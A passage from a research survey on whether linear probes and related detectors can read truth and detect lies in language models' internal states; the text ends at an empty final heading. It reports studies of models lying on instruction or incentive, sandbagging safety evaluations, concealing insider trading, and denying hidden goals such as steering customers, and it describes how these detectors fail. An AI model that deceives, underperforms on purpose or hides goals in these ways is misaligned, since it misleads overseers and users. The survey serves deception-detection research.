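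Long and colleagues did not intervene on these layers, but Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had already tried interventions in a larger model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, they instructed the model to lie about true–false questions and used probing and patching to identify five important layers. Intervening on 46 attention heads within those layers made the lying model answer honestly. This is better evidence that particular layers help produce the lie, although it doesn't show what a truth probe would detect there.

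### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a reversal in Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They placed each answer, "Yes" and "No", in the model's turn and read the activation at that word. A probe on these activations learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones when no conversation came before the question.

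They then put a short conversation before new questions. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. To measure the effect, they added up the differences between the probe's scores for the factual and non-factual answers:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

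The margin was clearly positive without the conversation. It shrank after the opposite-day instruction and became negative after the examples, so the probe tended to score the non-factual answers higher. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both kinds of probe reversed in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the original direction tracked which behaviour the model treats as correct. Post-training normally rewards factual answers, so the true answer is also the one treated as correct unless the prompt calls for a false one. The ally trials had the same ambiguity, but here the probe is applied to an answer already in the text, so it cannot be detecting the next word.

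They addressed this by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, while still labelling answers by whether they were factual. This pushes the probe to ignore which answer the conversation calls for, as mixed training does in the game. The effect depends on the labels. For their expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues instead labelled false statements as honest when the prompt asked for them, which trains a probe to track the answer the situation calls for.

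Adding one prompt that separates truth from the prescribed answer corrects only the kind of reversal in the training data. Probes trained this way still reversed on some questions during longer conversations in which the model played a role, so this training evidently does not guarantee a direction that follows the truth under every other prompt.

### What a below-chance result can show

An AUROC below 0.5 shows that the probe's score is related to the truth only if the AUROC is far enough from 0.5 to rule out chance. With 150 trials, half for each value of the secret bit, an uninformative probe would have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests. Results can also vary between runs. Jayabahu's ally-only probe had AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 in three runs on Qwen2.5-7B with instructions to deceive.

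If a probe tracks the answer the task calls for, its output can invert while the truth remains readable along another direction. Even a clear inversion therefore does not show that the model has lost the truth or represents falsehoods as true.

This result also does not show that training taught the model to hide what it knows. Jayabahu at first seemed to find such an effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ally-only AUROC was 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was instead instructed to deceive. But the instructed model lied to rivals less reliably than the trained one and made more mistakes with allies. In eight comparisons using Gemma and Qwen models, where both the trained and instructed versions always lied to rivals and told allies the truth, the AUROC was 0.000 for both.

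Researchers can check whether the truth is still readable by training a probe on honest and deceptive examples together and testing it on new deceptive ones. A high AUROC shows that it is, but a low one is weaker evidence that it isn't, because a linear probe may miss information the model stores in another form.

Passive reading may offer another way to separate the truth from the answer a situation calls for, because a bare statement doesn't call for an answer. A probe could be trained on bare statements and then applied unchanged to the game, the deceptive prompts and opposite day. This would test whether the truth direction found in passive reading still distinguishes true from false statements when the model has to say something false.

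## How conversation and role change the readout

Most claims that a model reads or writes have other text around them. A truth probe's output for the same claim can change when earlier sentences support or contradict it, when small talk follows it, or when the model is playing a character. Researchers disagree about how much playing a character changes the output.

### Sentences before a claim

*Truth-value judgment in language models* measures how the probe's score for a claim changes when a premise is placed before it. The models tested were Llama-2 7B and 13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. One dataset is about pictures that the model cannot see. Each prompt labels a description, such as "Four children are playing in some water", as correct, then labels a claim, such as "The children are wet", as correct or incorrect. The other dataset consists of school science questions,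 with a premise such as "Fog is made of water droplets" before a proposed answer.

The probe reads the word "correct" or "incorrect" after the claim. Its outputs for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, combine into one score:

score = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

A score above 0.5 means that the probe leans towards the claim being true. The researchers then called the premise incorrect, exchanged it for an unrelated one, replaced it with random letters, or removed it. They measured five kinds of error:

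- A supporting premise lowers the score, or a contradicting one raises it.
- Random letters in place of the premise change the score.
- An unrelated premise changes the score.
- A premise still pushes the score in its usual direction after the prompt has called it incorrect.
- The score depends on whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect.

No model can avoid both of the last two errors, because calling a premise incorrect should affect a model that relies on the prompt but not one that relies on its own knowledge. The researchers divide every error except the wrong-way error by the real premise's effect. For example, if a claim scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after a supporting premise, the premise's effect is 0.3. If random letters raise the score to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

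The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B from linear probes fitted on claims without a premise. Claims without a premise scored 0.50 on average in both datasets.

| Claim | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Science, supported | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science, contradicted | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Pictures, supported | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pictures, contradicted | 0.31 | 0.28 |

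The probes responded to premises although their training data contained none. Calling the premise incorrect removed much of its effect on science questions but none of its effect on picture descriptions. For example, "The children are wet" still scored high after the prompt had rejected the description of children playing in water. This resembles the probes' failure on negated statements.

Random letters and unrelated premises also moved these probes' scores about as much as real premises did, with errors between 0.90 and 1.11. Fitting the probes on claims with premises lowered these errors to between 0.52 and 0.72. Real premises pushed the score consistently in one direction, but the errors don't measure direction, so they don't show whether random letters did the same. The researchers also found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so choosing a different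 layer would not give an accurate reading free of context.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they shifted the activations of premises in Llama-2-13B and scored the claim that followed. They applied the shift at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, in layers 8 to 14. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the scores of claims it supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised those of claims it contradicted. A sentence's position along the truth direction therefore modestly affects the position of a later sentence.

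### When text follows the claim

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested what happens when the false claim is not the last thing in the text. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three formats of short conversation, each ending with a true or false claim by the assistant. Every format has four variants:

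- The conversation ends with the claim.
- Small talk follows the claim.
- The conversation ends with the claim and a fixed closing phrase that asks the model to consider whether it contains a lie.
- Small talk follows the claim, and the same closing phrase comes last.

The researchers wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so all the text is off-policy. Their probes read the last token at layers 12 to 20 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and every test used a topic absent from the probes' training data.

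Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to conversations that ended with the claim, but very poorly to those with small talk after it. Training on one of the short conversation formats did not solve the problem. The closing phrase, which asked about truth, greatly improved transfer from short to longer conversations in all three formats, but slightly lowered accuracy among the short ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also tested a control phrase that asked the model to count letters, and it helped less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ending every conversation with the same words, and the rest from asking about truth, which turns the task into judging.

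The last token of the longer conversation belongs to a different sentence from the claim, so the poor transfer does not mean that the model loses the information once the conversation moves on. Later tokens cannot change earlier activations, so the activation at the end of the claim is identical with and without the small talk, and a probe applied there would do equally well in both cases. A detector could avoid the problem by scoring every sentence at its end.

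These results concern the probe's direction, not its cutoff, because the researchers subtracted the average activation for each topic and format before fitting or testing the probe. Someone checking a single conversation would not have those averages.

### Conversations that reverse the readout

Lampinen and colleagues found a change that reading position cannot explain, because their probe always reads the "Yes" or "No" answer. They applied the version trained with opposite-day examples to new questions at successive points in longer conversations with Gemma 3 27B.

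They again measured the margin between factual and non-factual answers. If "No" is the factual answer to a question and scores 2 while "Yes" scores −1, that question contributes 3. If a conversation changes the score for "No" to −1 and the score for "Yes" to 1, the question contributes −2. Raising both scores equally doesn't change the margin. But a few strongly reversed questions can make the overall margin negative even when the factual answer still scores higher on most questions.

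One conversation was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers replayed both as if it had. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both cases. Gemma's own accuracy changed in the same way:

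| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal on chakras is clearer than the one on consciousness, because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute. It made little difference who wrote Gemma's side of the conversation. The margin also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies.

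Several variations suggest that the readout follows the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being argued. These swings are hard to explain as changes in what the model knows. In the chakra conversation, adding a turn in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin back towards the factual answers, though not above zero. Explicit fiction had a weaker effect. Having the model write a story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed it less than the conversations did, but this comparison rests on only two stories.

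The reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could read general facts reliably. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. The smallest model may also have been worse at following the conversation.

### Role-play that barely moves the readout

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests the opposite. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played 15 characters, including ten historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers collected false claims the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

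They used a truth probe trained on bare statements and put each claim in the user's turn. To compare different models, they rescaled the probe's score s using its average on ordinary false and true statements, m_false and m_true:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

This score is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The lift is the change in this score after training. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 replies written in character produced a lift of only 0.05, from 0.38 to 0.43, for claims the character would have believed. The probe already scored these old misconceptions well above ordinary falsehoods before any role-play.

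A more intensive method, Open Character Training, produced a lift of 0.124. It first trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. The largest lift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Here the data was bad medical advice, and after fine-tuning, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

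The 0.28 lift comes from different claims, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Some of these, such as calling Hitler a visionary leader, are partly value judgements, but denials alone had a lift of 0.29, compared with 0.01 for ordinary factual falsehoods. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe on the misaligned model. When they kept the original probe, the lift for denials rose to 0.48, so the refitting did not cause the lift.

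The models' behaviour partly matched the probe results. The researchers had each model assert a false claim and then told it that many experts disagree. Llama defended its claim 14% of the time after persona fine-tuning and 56% after emergent misalignment. But Open Character Training led to the highest rate, 62%, even though it raised the probe's score less than emergent misalignment did. A model can therefore firmly defend a claim even when the probe's score for that claim has changed little.

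The increases above come from fine-tuning. When Llama was given only a system prompt describing the character, it answered every identity question in character. The probe's scores fell for both true and false claims, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those it would have rejected. Prompted role-play therefore shifted the readout in the same direction that Lampinen and colleagues found, but it did not move the falsehoods the character would have believed into the range of true statements.

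### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Political roles provide a third case. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican". They had trained truth probes without any role on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia. On 360 statements about subjects such as climate change and election integrity, the probes' scores slanted towards the politics of the role. The three designs differ in several ways at once:

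| | Lampinen and colleagues | The role-play study | Kozlowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | a conversation | prompt, examples or fine-tuning | one-line prompt |
| Probe trained on | "Yes" and "No" answers | bare statements | statements in a prompt |
| Reading position | the answer word | end of the statement | end of the prompt |
| Claims | consciousness, chakras | outdated beliefs | political controversies |
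| Effect on the readout | reversal | small shift | political slant |

#### Whose turn the claim is in

A model playing Darwin might treat a sentence from the user differently from one it says itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* raises this objection, noting that placing false statements in the user's turn leaves it unclear whether the model would say them. But the role-play researchers also scored their statements in the assistant's turn and report, without giving figures, that the results did not change significantly. That counts against this explanation, as does the fact that the political roles affected the readout before the model had said anything.

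The exact token may still matter. Kozlowski and colleagues also measured how political roles change the relations between concepts such as "liberal" and "good". The two roles differed about twice as much at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, as when averaged over the prompt. A "Yes" also differs from a full statement because its content depends entirely on the question and conversation before it. Moving full statements into the assistant's turn does not test for this.

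#### What the claim is about

The conversations reversed answers only on their own topic. But relevance to the role is not enough to cause a reversal, because claims about the aether moved little even though the aether is within Darwin's beliefs.

How settled the claim is may matter more. Before any conversation, Gemma correctly answered 99% of general questions, but only 86% of questions about consciousness and 78% about chakras. The political statements were controversial by design, while the historical beliefs are errors that science corrected long ago. Comparing contested and settled claims under the same role and with the same probe would test this.

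#### How the researchers trained the probe

The probe whose readout reversed was trained on answers in the assistant's turn, so it had more opportunity than a probe trained on bare statements to learn which answer suits the situation.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has the best evidence that a probe's training data matters. It tests eight existing linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data, on 8,916 answers that three models wrote themselves, either as a helpful assistant or as characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The models include Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which the two conflicting studies used. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character prompt, so the prompt could not be used to tell them apart. In further tests, many of the probes responded to other properties, such as how probable an answer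 was or whether it complied with an instruction.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with the model's instructions. This probe separated true from false answers better than the other eight probes. Truth can therefore remain readable while a model plays a character who denies it. But these characters came from short prompts, so the result does not show whether the new probe would still work in a long conversation about chakras.

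#### What the researchers measured

The margin compares the scores of opposite answers to one question. The lift compares a false claim's score only with its earlier score, so a small lift could hide a reversal caused by a sharp fall in the corresponding true claim's score.

The role-play researchers checked truths that a character would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before it. Under prompting, the probe scores for these truths did not fall significantly more than those for other truths. But the researchers measured this at layer 30 of Llama, where their probe performs at chance on statements in a chat template. After persona fine-tuning, they found the same result at layer 56, where the probe works, so a hidden reversal is unlikely at least in that case.

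The probe's training and the reading position seem the most promising explanations, but no experiment has varied them separately. A researcher could hold a long conversation with a model playing Darwin and ask whether the aether transmits light. The researcher could then score both "Yes" and the full statement with two probes, one trained on answers and one trained on bare statements, to see which difference matters.

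### Following an answer across turns

A conversation can also affect the readout when the model isn't playing a role. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions and then had the user ask again, agree, or call the answer wrong and offer another. Tran trained a probe on final-layer activations, averaged over the answer, to predict whether first answers were correct, then froze it and applied it to the second answers.

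On 200 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its wrong answers when the user asked again, and 65 when the user offered the correct answer. The truth readout's score rose by 0.64 on average when a wrong answer became correct, as a truth readout should, but it also rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the answer stayed wrong. The score fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. Tran concludes that on this model the score follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

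The probe also ranked answers less accurately after the user argued for a wrong answer, with its AUROC on held-out questions falling from 0.85 to 0.65. The AUROC of the model's self-judgement stayed at about 0.86. The probe therefore was not just reading the model's later judgement of its answer, although Lu's results might suggest that it was.

At first the rise on wrong answers seemed general, since it appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. But the probe had been scoring questions from its own training data. It separated right from wrong first answers there almost perfectly, so the wrong ones started near zero and could hardly do anything but rise. Tran repeated the test on questions the probe had not seen. These are the average changes for answers that stayed wrong:

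| Model | User asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | negative | negative |
| Phi-4 | negative | negative |

Only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B show a clear rise after both messages, and the intervals for Qwen2-7B include zero. The probes ranked first answers reasonably well on all six models, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.85, so the failures to replicate are not due to probes that learned nothing.

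## What this means for detecting lies from internal states

A lie detector needs a different target from a truth probe, because someone who lies says something they believe is false, whether or not it is false.

| The model takes the capital to be | It answers | Is the answer true? | Does the model take its answer to be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | no |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | no |
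| Canberra | Sydney | no | yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | yes |

*Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a statement that the model believes to be false a knowing falsehood. A probe that perfectly tracked objective correctness would wrongly flag false statements that the model believes, and would miss true statements that the model believes to be false. A probe that tracked the model's own judgement would identify knowing falsehoods whether or not the statement was true. Lu found that probes on produced answers follow self-judgement more closely than correctness, which makes them less suited to detecting errors but could make them more suited to detecting lies. However, Lu measured self-judgement by asking the model, and a model that lies in its answer may also lie when asked whether that answer is correct.

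Lying also requires an intent to deceive. A model writing a novel produces many statements it takes to be false without trying to mislead anyone. A model can also mislead someone with true statements, for example by leaving out an important fact.

### Why lies are hard to label

Testing a lie detector requires examples that researchers know to be lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that a model's false answer may not be strategic deception.

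A false answer may be a reflex. If researchers fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the model is probably just responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could test this by checking whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers could test a model in a similar way by changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the answer changes.

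The model may also be playing a role. One benchmark prompt casts it as a guard who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but wrote stage directions between its lines of dialogue, as in a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. If a detector doesn't flag this response, it may have missed a lie, or it may be correct because the model was writing fiction.

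Finally, the prompt may change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity unless they gave it strong evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed the model's belief. If they are right, "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake. Similarly, when a truth readout reverses over a long conversation, researchers cannot easily tell whether the model is lying or has changed its verdict.

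Examples of a model saying something it believes is false are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, because researchers don't have to establish a motive. They still have to establish what the model believes, and its written reasoning can help if the model writes there that its answer is false. But labels based on this reasoning cover only the lies that the model writes about, and a detector could score well on them by picking up the written plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this way of labeling lies sound for current models but doubt that it will be enough for future ones.

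### Training on instructions to lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided labelling the model's beliefs by training a probe on what they had told the model to do. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how this instruction-pair probe works. One prompt tells the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers put the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", in the model's turn after each prompt and train a linear probe to tell which prompt came before it.

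The probe does not use the last five tokens of the statement, so it reads activations from before the model has processed the whole claim. Even with those tokens, a statement's truth could not predict the label, because each statement appears under both prompts, unlike in Jayabahu's ally trials. The probe therefore learns whatever the instruction changes in the activations. That could be an intention to deceive, but could also be a trace of the word "deceptive" or a shift towards fiction.

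Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests of strategic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, and that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), later found a discrepancy in the released code that set the cutoff. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

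#### Different prompts for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard instruction-pair probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers by Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. The highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the prompt instructs the model to lie. The lowest was 0.374, on a test in which the situation pressures the model to deny facts it has learned. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

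Across 2,000 probes that differed in the prompt pair, training statements, tokens and layer, the prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer for only 2.7%. The probes covered just three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model, so depth could matter more than the 2.7% suggests. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

They then wrote prompt pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure:

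| Probe | Average AUROC on the ten sets |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt pair | 0.689 |
| Single best pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type pair for each set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on the test about denying known facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Part of the gain must come from choosing the best of many probes on the test data, although the researchers report that probes matched to the type of deception often beat the standard probe on synthetic examples where they knew the type in advance.

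Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations separate honest from deceptive answers within those sets. But a probe can score this well using any feature that differs between the two groups, including features of the prompt, so these results do not show that it would detect lies outside the set it was trained on.

#### Lies without an instruction

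A deployed model may lie when nobody has told it to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact. For instructed deception, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. For spontaneous deception, it gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a language model judged whether the answer was honest.

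| Trained on → tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |

The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies were partly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. But a probe trained on spontaneous lies transferred better than one trained on instructed lies. Luikham suggests two possible reasons. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on more obvious lies. Or the noisier labels for spontaneous lies may have discouraged the probe from relying on details of one setting.

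The difference may also come from how the data are labeled. In the instructed data, the instruction determines the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous data, both honest and deceptive answers follow prompts with an incentive to deceive, so the probe has to find something that depends on the answer. The result at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, is consistent with this: a probe trained on the spontaneous data had an AUROC of only 0.604 on spontaneous lies.

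Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to classify the kind of lie. A probe trained on instructed deception correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for one trained on spontaneous deception. A detector can therefore detect lies fairly well without distinguishing between kinds of lie.

Strong steering is not evidence that a direction is good for detection. Directions taken from the last prompt token changed the model's behaviour most, even though probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception there. The instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46.

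These results all come from one model, and every lie it tells is about a fact given in its prompt. Detecting a contradiction with the prompt may be easier than detecting a lie about something the model learned in training.

### Asking about the answer afterwards

*Telling FIBS* instead turns the claim the model produced into one it has to judge. After the model answers, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers write "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn and apply the probe to the follow-up question and reply. "Yes" is true if the original answer was honest and false if it was a lie. "No" is the reverse, so after a lie it is a confession.

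The training data, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In about three quarters of them, the researchers added a follow-up question to an existing conversation. Honest and deceptive original answers are each paired with both honest and deceptive replies to the follow-up, so neither the original answer nor the word "Yes" determines the label by itself.

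The researchers can label so many lies because they concentrate on falsehoods that anyone can identify from the transcript, such as a model misreporting the result of a search shown earlier. They call these contextual falsehoods. Introspective falsehoods, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, also depend on facts about the model. The researchers train the probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and test them on introspective ones.

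To score an answer, they take the difference between two probe outputs:

contrast score = f(answer, "Yes") − f(answer, "No")

Here f is the probe's estimate that the reply is false. Suppose that a lie in an ordinary conversation gets 0.5 with "Yes" and 0.2 with "No", while an honest answer in a role-play gets 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer looks more like a lie if we use only the "Yes" scores. But its contrast score, "Yes" minus "No", is −0.2, while the lie's is +0.3. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally, much as the method of Burns and colleagues removes the effect of the answer word.

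The probes range from linear ones to an "axial probe", a small neural network that combines information across tokens and six layers. At a cutoff that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probes also caught more of the AI agents' unwanted actions than text monitors without access to the agents' reasoning did.

#### Denying a hidden goal

The researchers tested introspective lies with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unwanted property, in this case a hidden goal that they deny when asked. In one comparison, two models deny the same goal, but only one has it. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, which left transcripts of the same form. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a cutoff set on in-distribution data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

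This comparison keeps the goal the same but uses two models, so a probe might respond to the difference in their weights. The main test asks one model about its own goal and about goals it does not have. In that test, a probe might respond to the topic, because the model's training included its own goal. Together, the two tests make each explanation less likely.

AUROC in the main test varied widely across the eight models. It was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% for a model that deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English and denies doing so.

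The researchers argue that this last model may not believe that it has the goal when it denies it. The denials originally followed reasoning that revealed the goal, so removing that reasoning may have left the model without a reminder of it. When the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%, which supports their explanation. But the example may also give the probe evidence that contradicts the denial, which would make the test more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on.

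Another model had the goal of steering enterprise customers towards a particular cloud provider, but behaved normally with free-tier users. It denied having this goal to both groups. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier users. The free-tier denials might not count as lies if the model believes it has no such goal when serving those users. Either way, a pre-release auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would not learn how it treats enterprise customers.

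#### Two studies of the same models

Seven of these eight models came from the AISI researchers, who had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared lies that a prompt induced with lies that training had instilled. The table gives medians for three of their detectors, with the result for prompted lies first and the one for trained lies second:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
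| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes rank answers equally well, but the instruction-pair probe has a balanced accuracy close to chance, so its cutoff must be part of the problem. The AISI researchers had set the cutoffs so that 1% of ordinary assistant answers would count as lies, and they did not suit the new models. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

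Probes can also fail without fine-tuning. When the AISI researchers prompted the original models to hide what they knew about the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe was still near chance, so it seems not to suit this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in the same test, but it loses accuracy after fine-tuning.

FAR.AI's better results could come from more varied training data, a more complex probe or the contrast between "Yes" and "No". The probe's complexity is unlikely to be the main reason, because a much simpler measure did about as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. Even if a model would still reply "Yes" after a lie, it may do so with less confidence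 than after an honest answer. On these denials, then, most of the useful information seems to be available in how the model answers that question.

The follow-up question also helped detect something close to sycophantic lying, on which factual truth probes had failed. The FAR.AI researchers selected questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. When they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, both the axial probe and the model's reply probabilities had near-perfect AUROC except in the smaller models.

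### From scores to alarms

Even a detector that catches 94% of lies with 3% false positives would mostly raise false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Then 100,000 answers include 100 lies, and the detector catches 94 of them. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 2,997. Only 94 of the 3,091 alarms, or about 3%, are correct.

In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share b of answers that are lies, the share of alarms that are right is

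r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

| Share of answers that are lies | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

Test sets with equal numbers of lies and honest answers correspond to the top row. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be correct.

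A detector still has some use when only 3% of the answers it flags are lies. A flagged answer is about 30 times as likely to be a lie as one picked at random, so checking flagged answers first makes good use of an investigator's limited time. *Did you lie?* calls this the "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among many. The "strong hope" is to make high-confidence claims about what a model believes, which the AISI researchers consider well out of reach for current methods.

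Checking the same conversation repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per check gives a 40% chance of a false alarm over ten checks, and a 3% rate gives a 26% chance. The false-positive rate therefore has to be measured over whatever an operator reviews, which may be a whole conversation rather than a single answer.

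A probe with a good AUROC can still fail when it is used with a fixed cutoff. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. One had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a cutoff chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate. Other cutoffs, chosen for a 10% false-alarm rate, gave 19% to 20% on the test cases. A lie detector's cutoff can fail in the same ways, though these probes do not detect lies.

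Low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, a researcher needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent honest cases. This is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, but nearly 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Ten answers from one conversation do not count as ten independent cases. Even with enough data, the guarantee applies only if the honest cases resemble those that the detector will meet in use.

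### Probes in deployed systems

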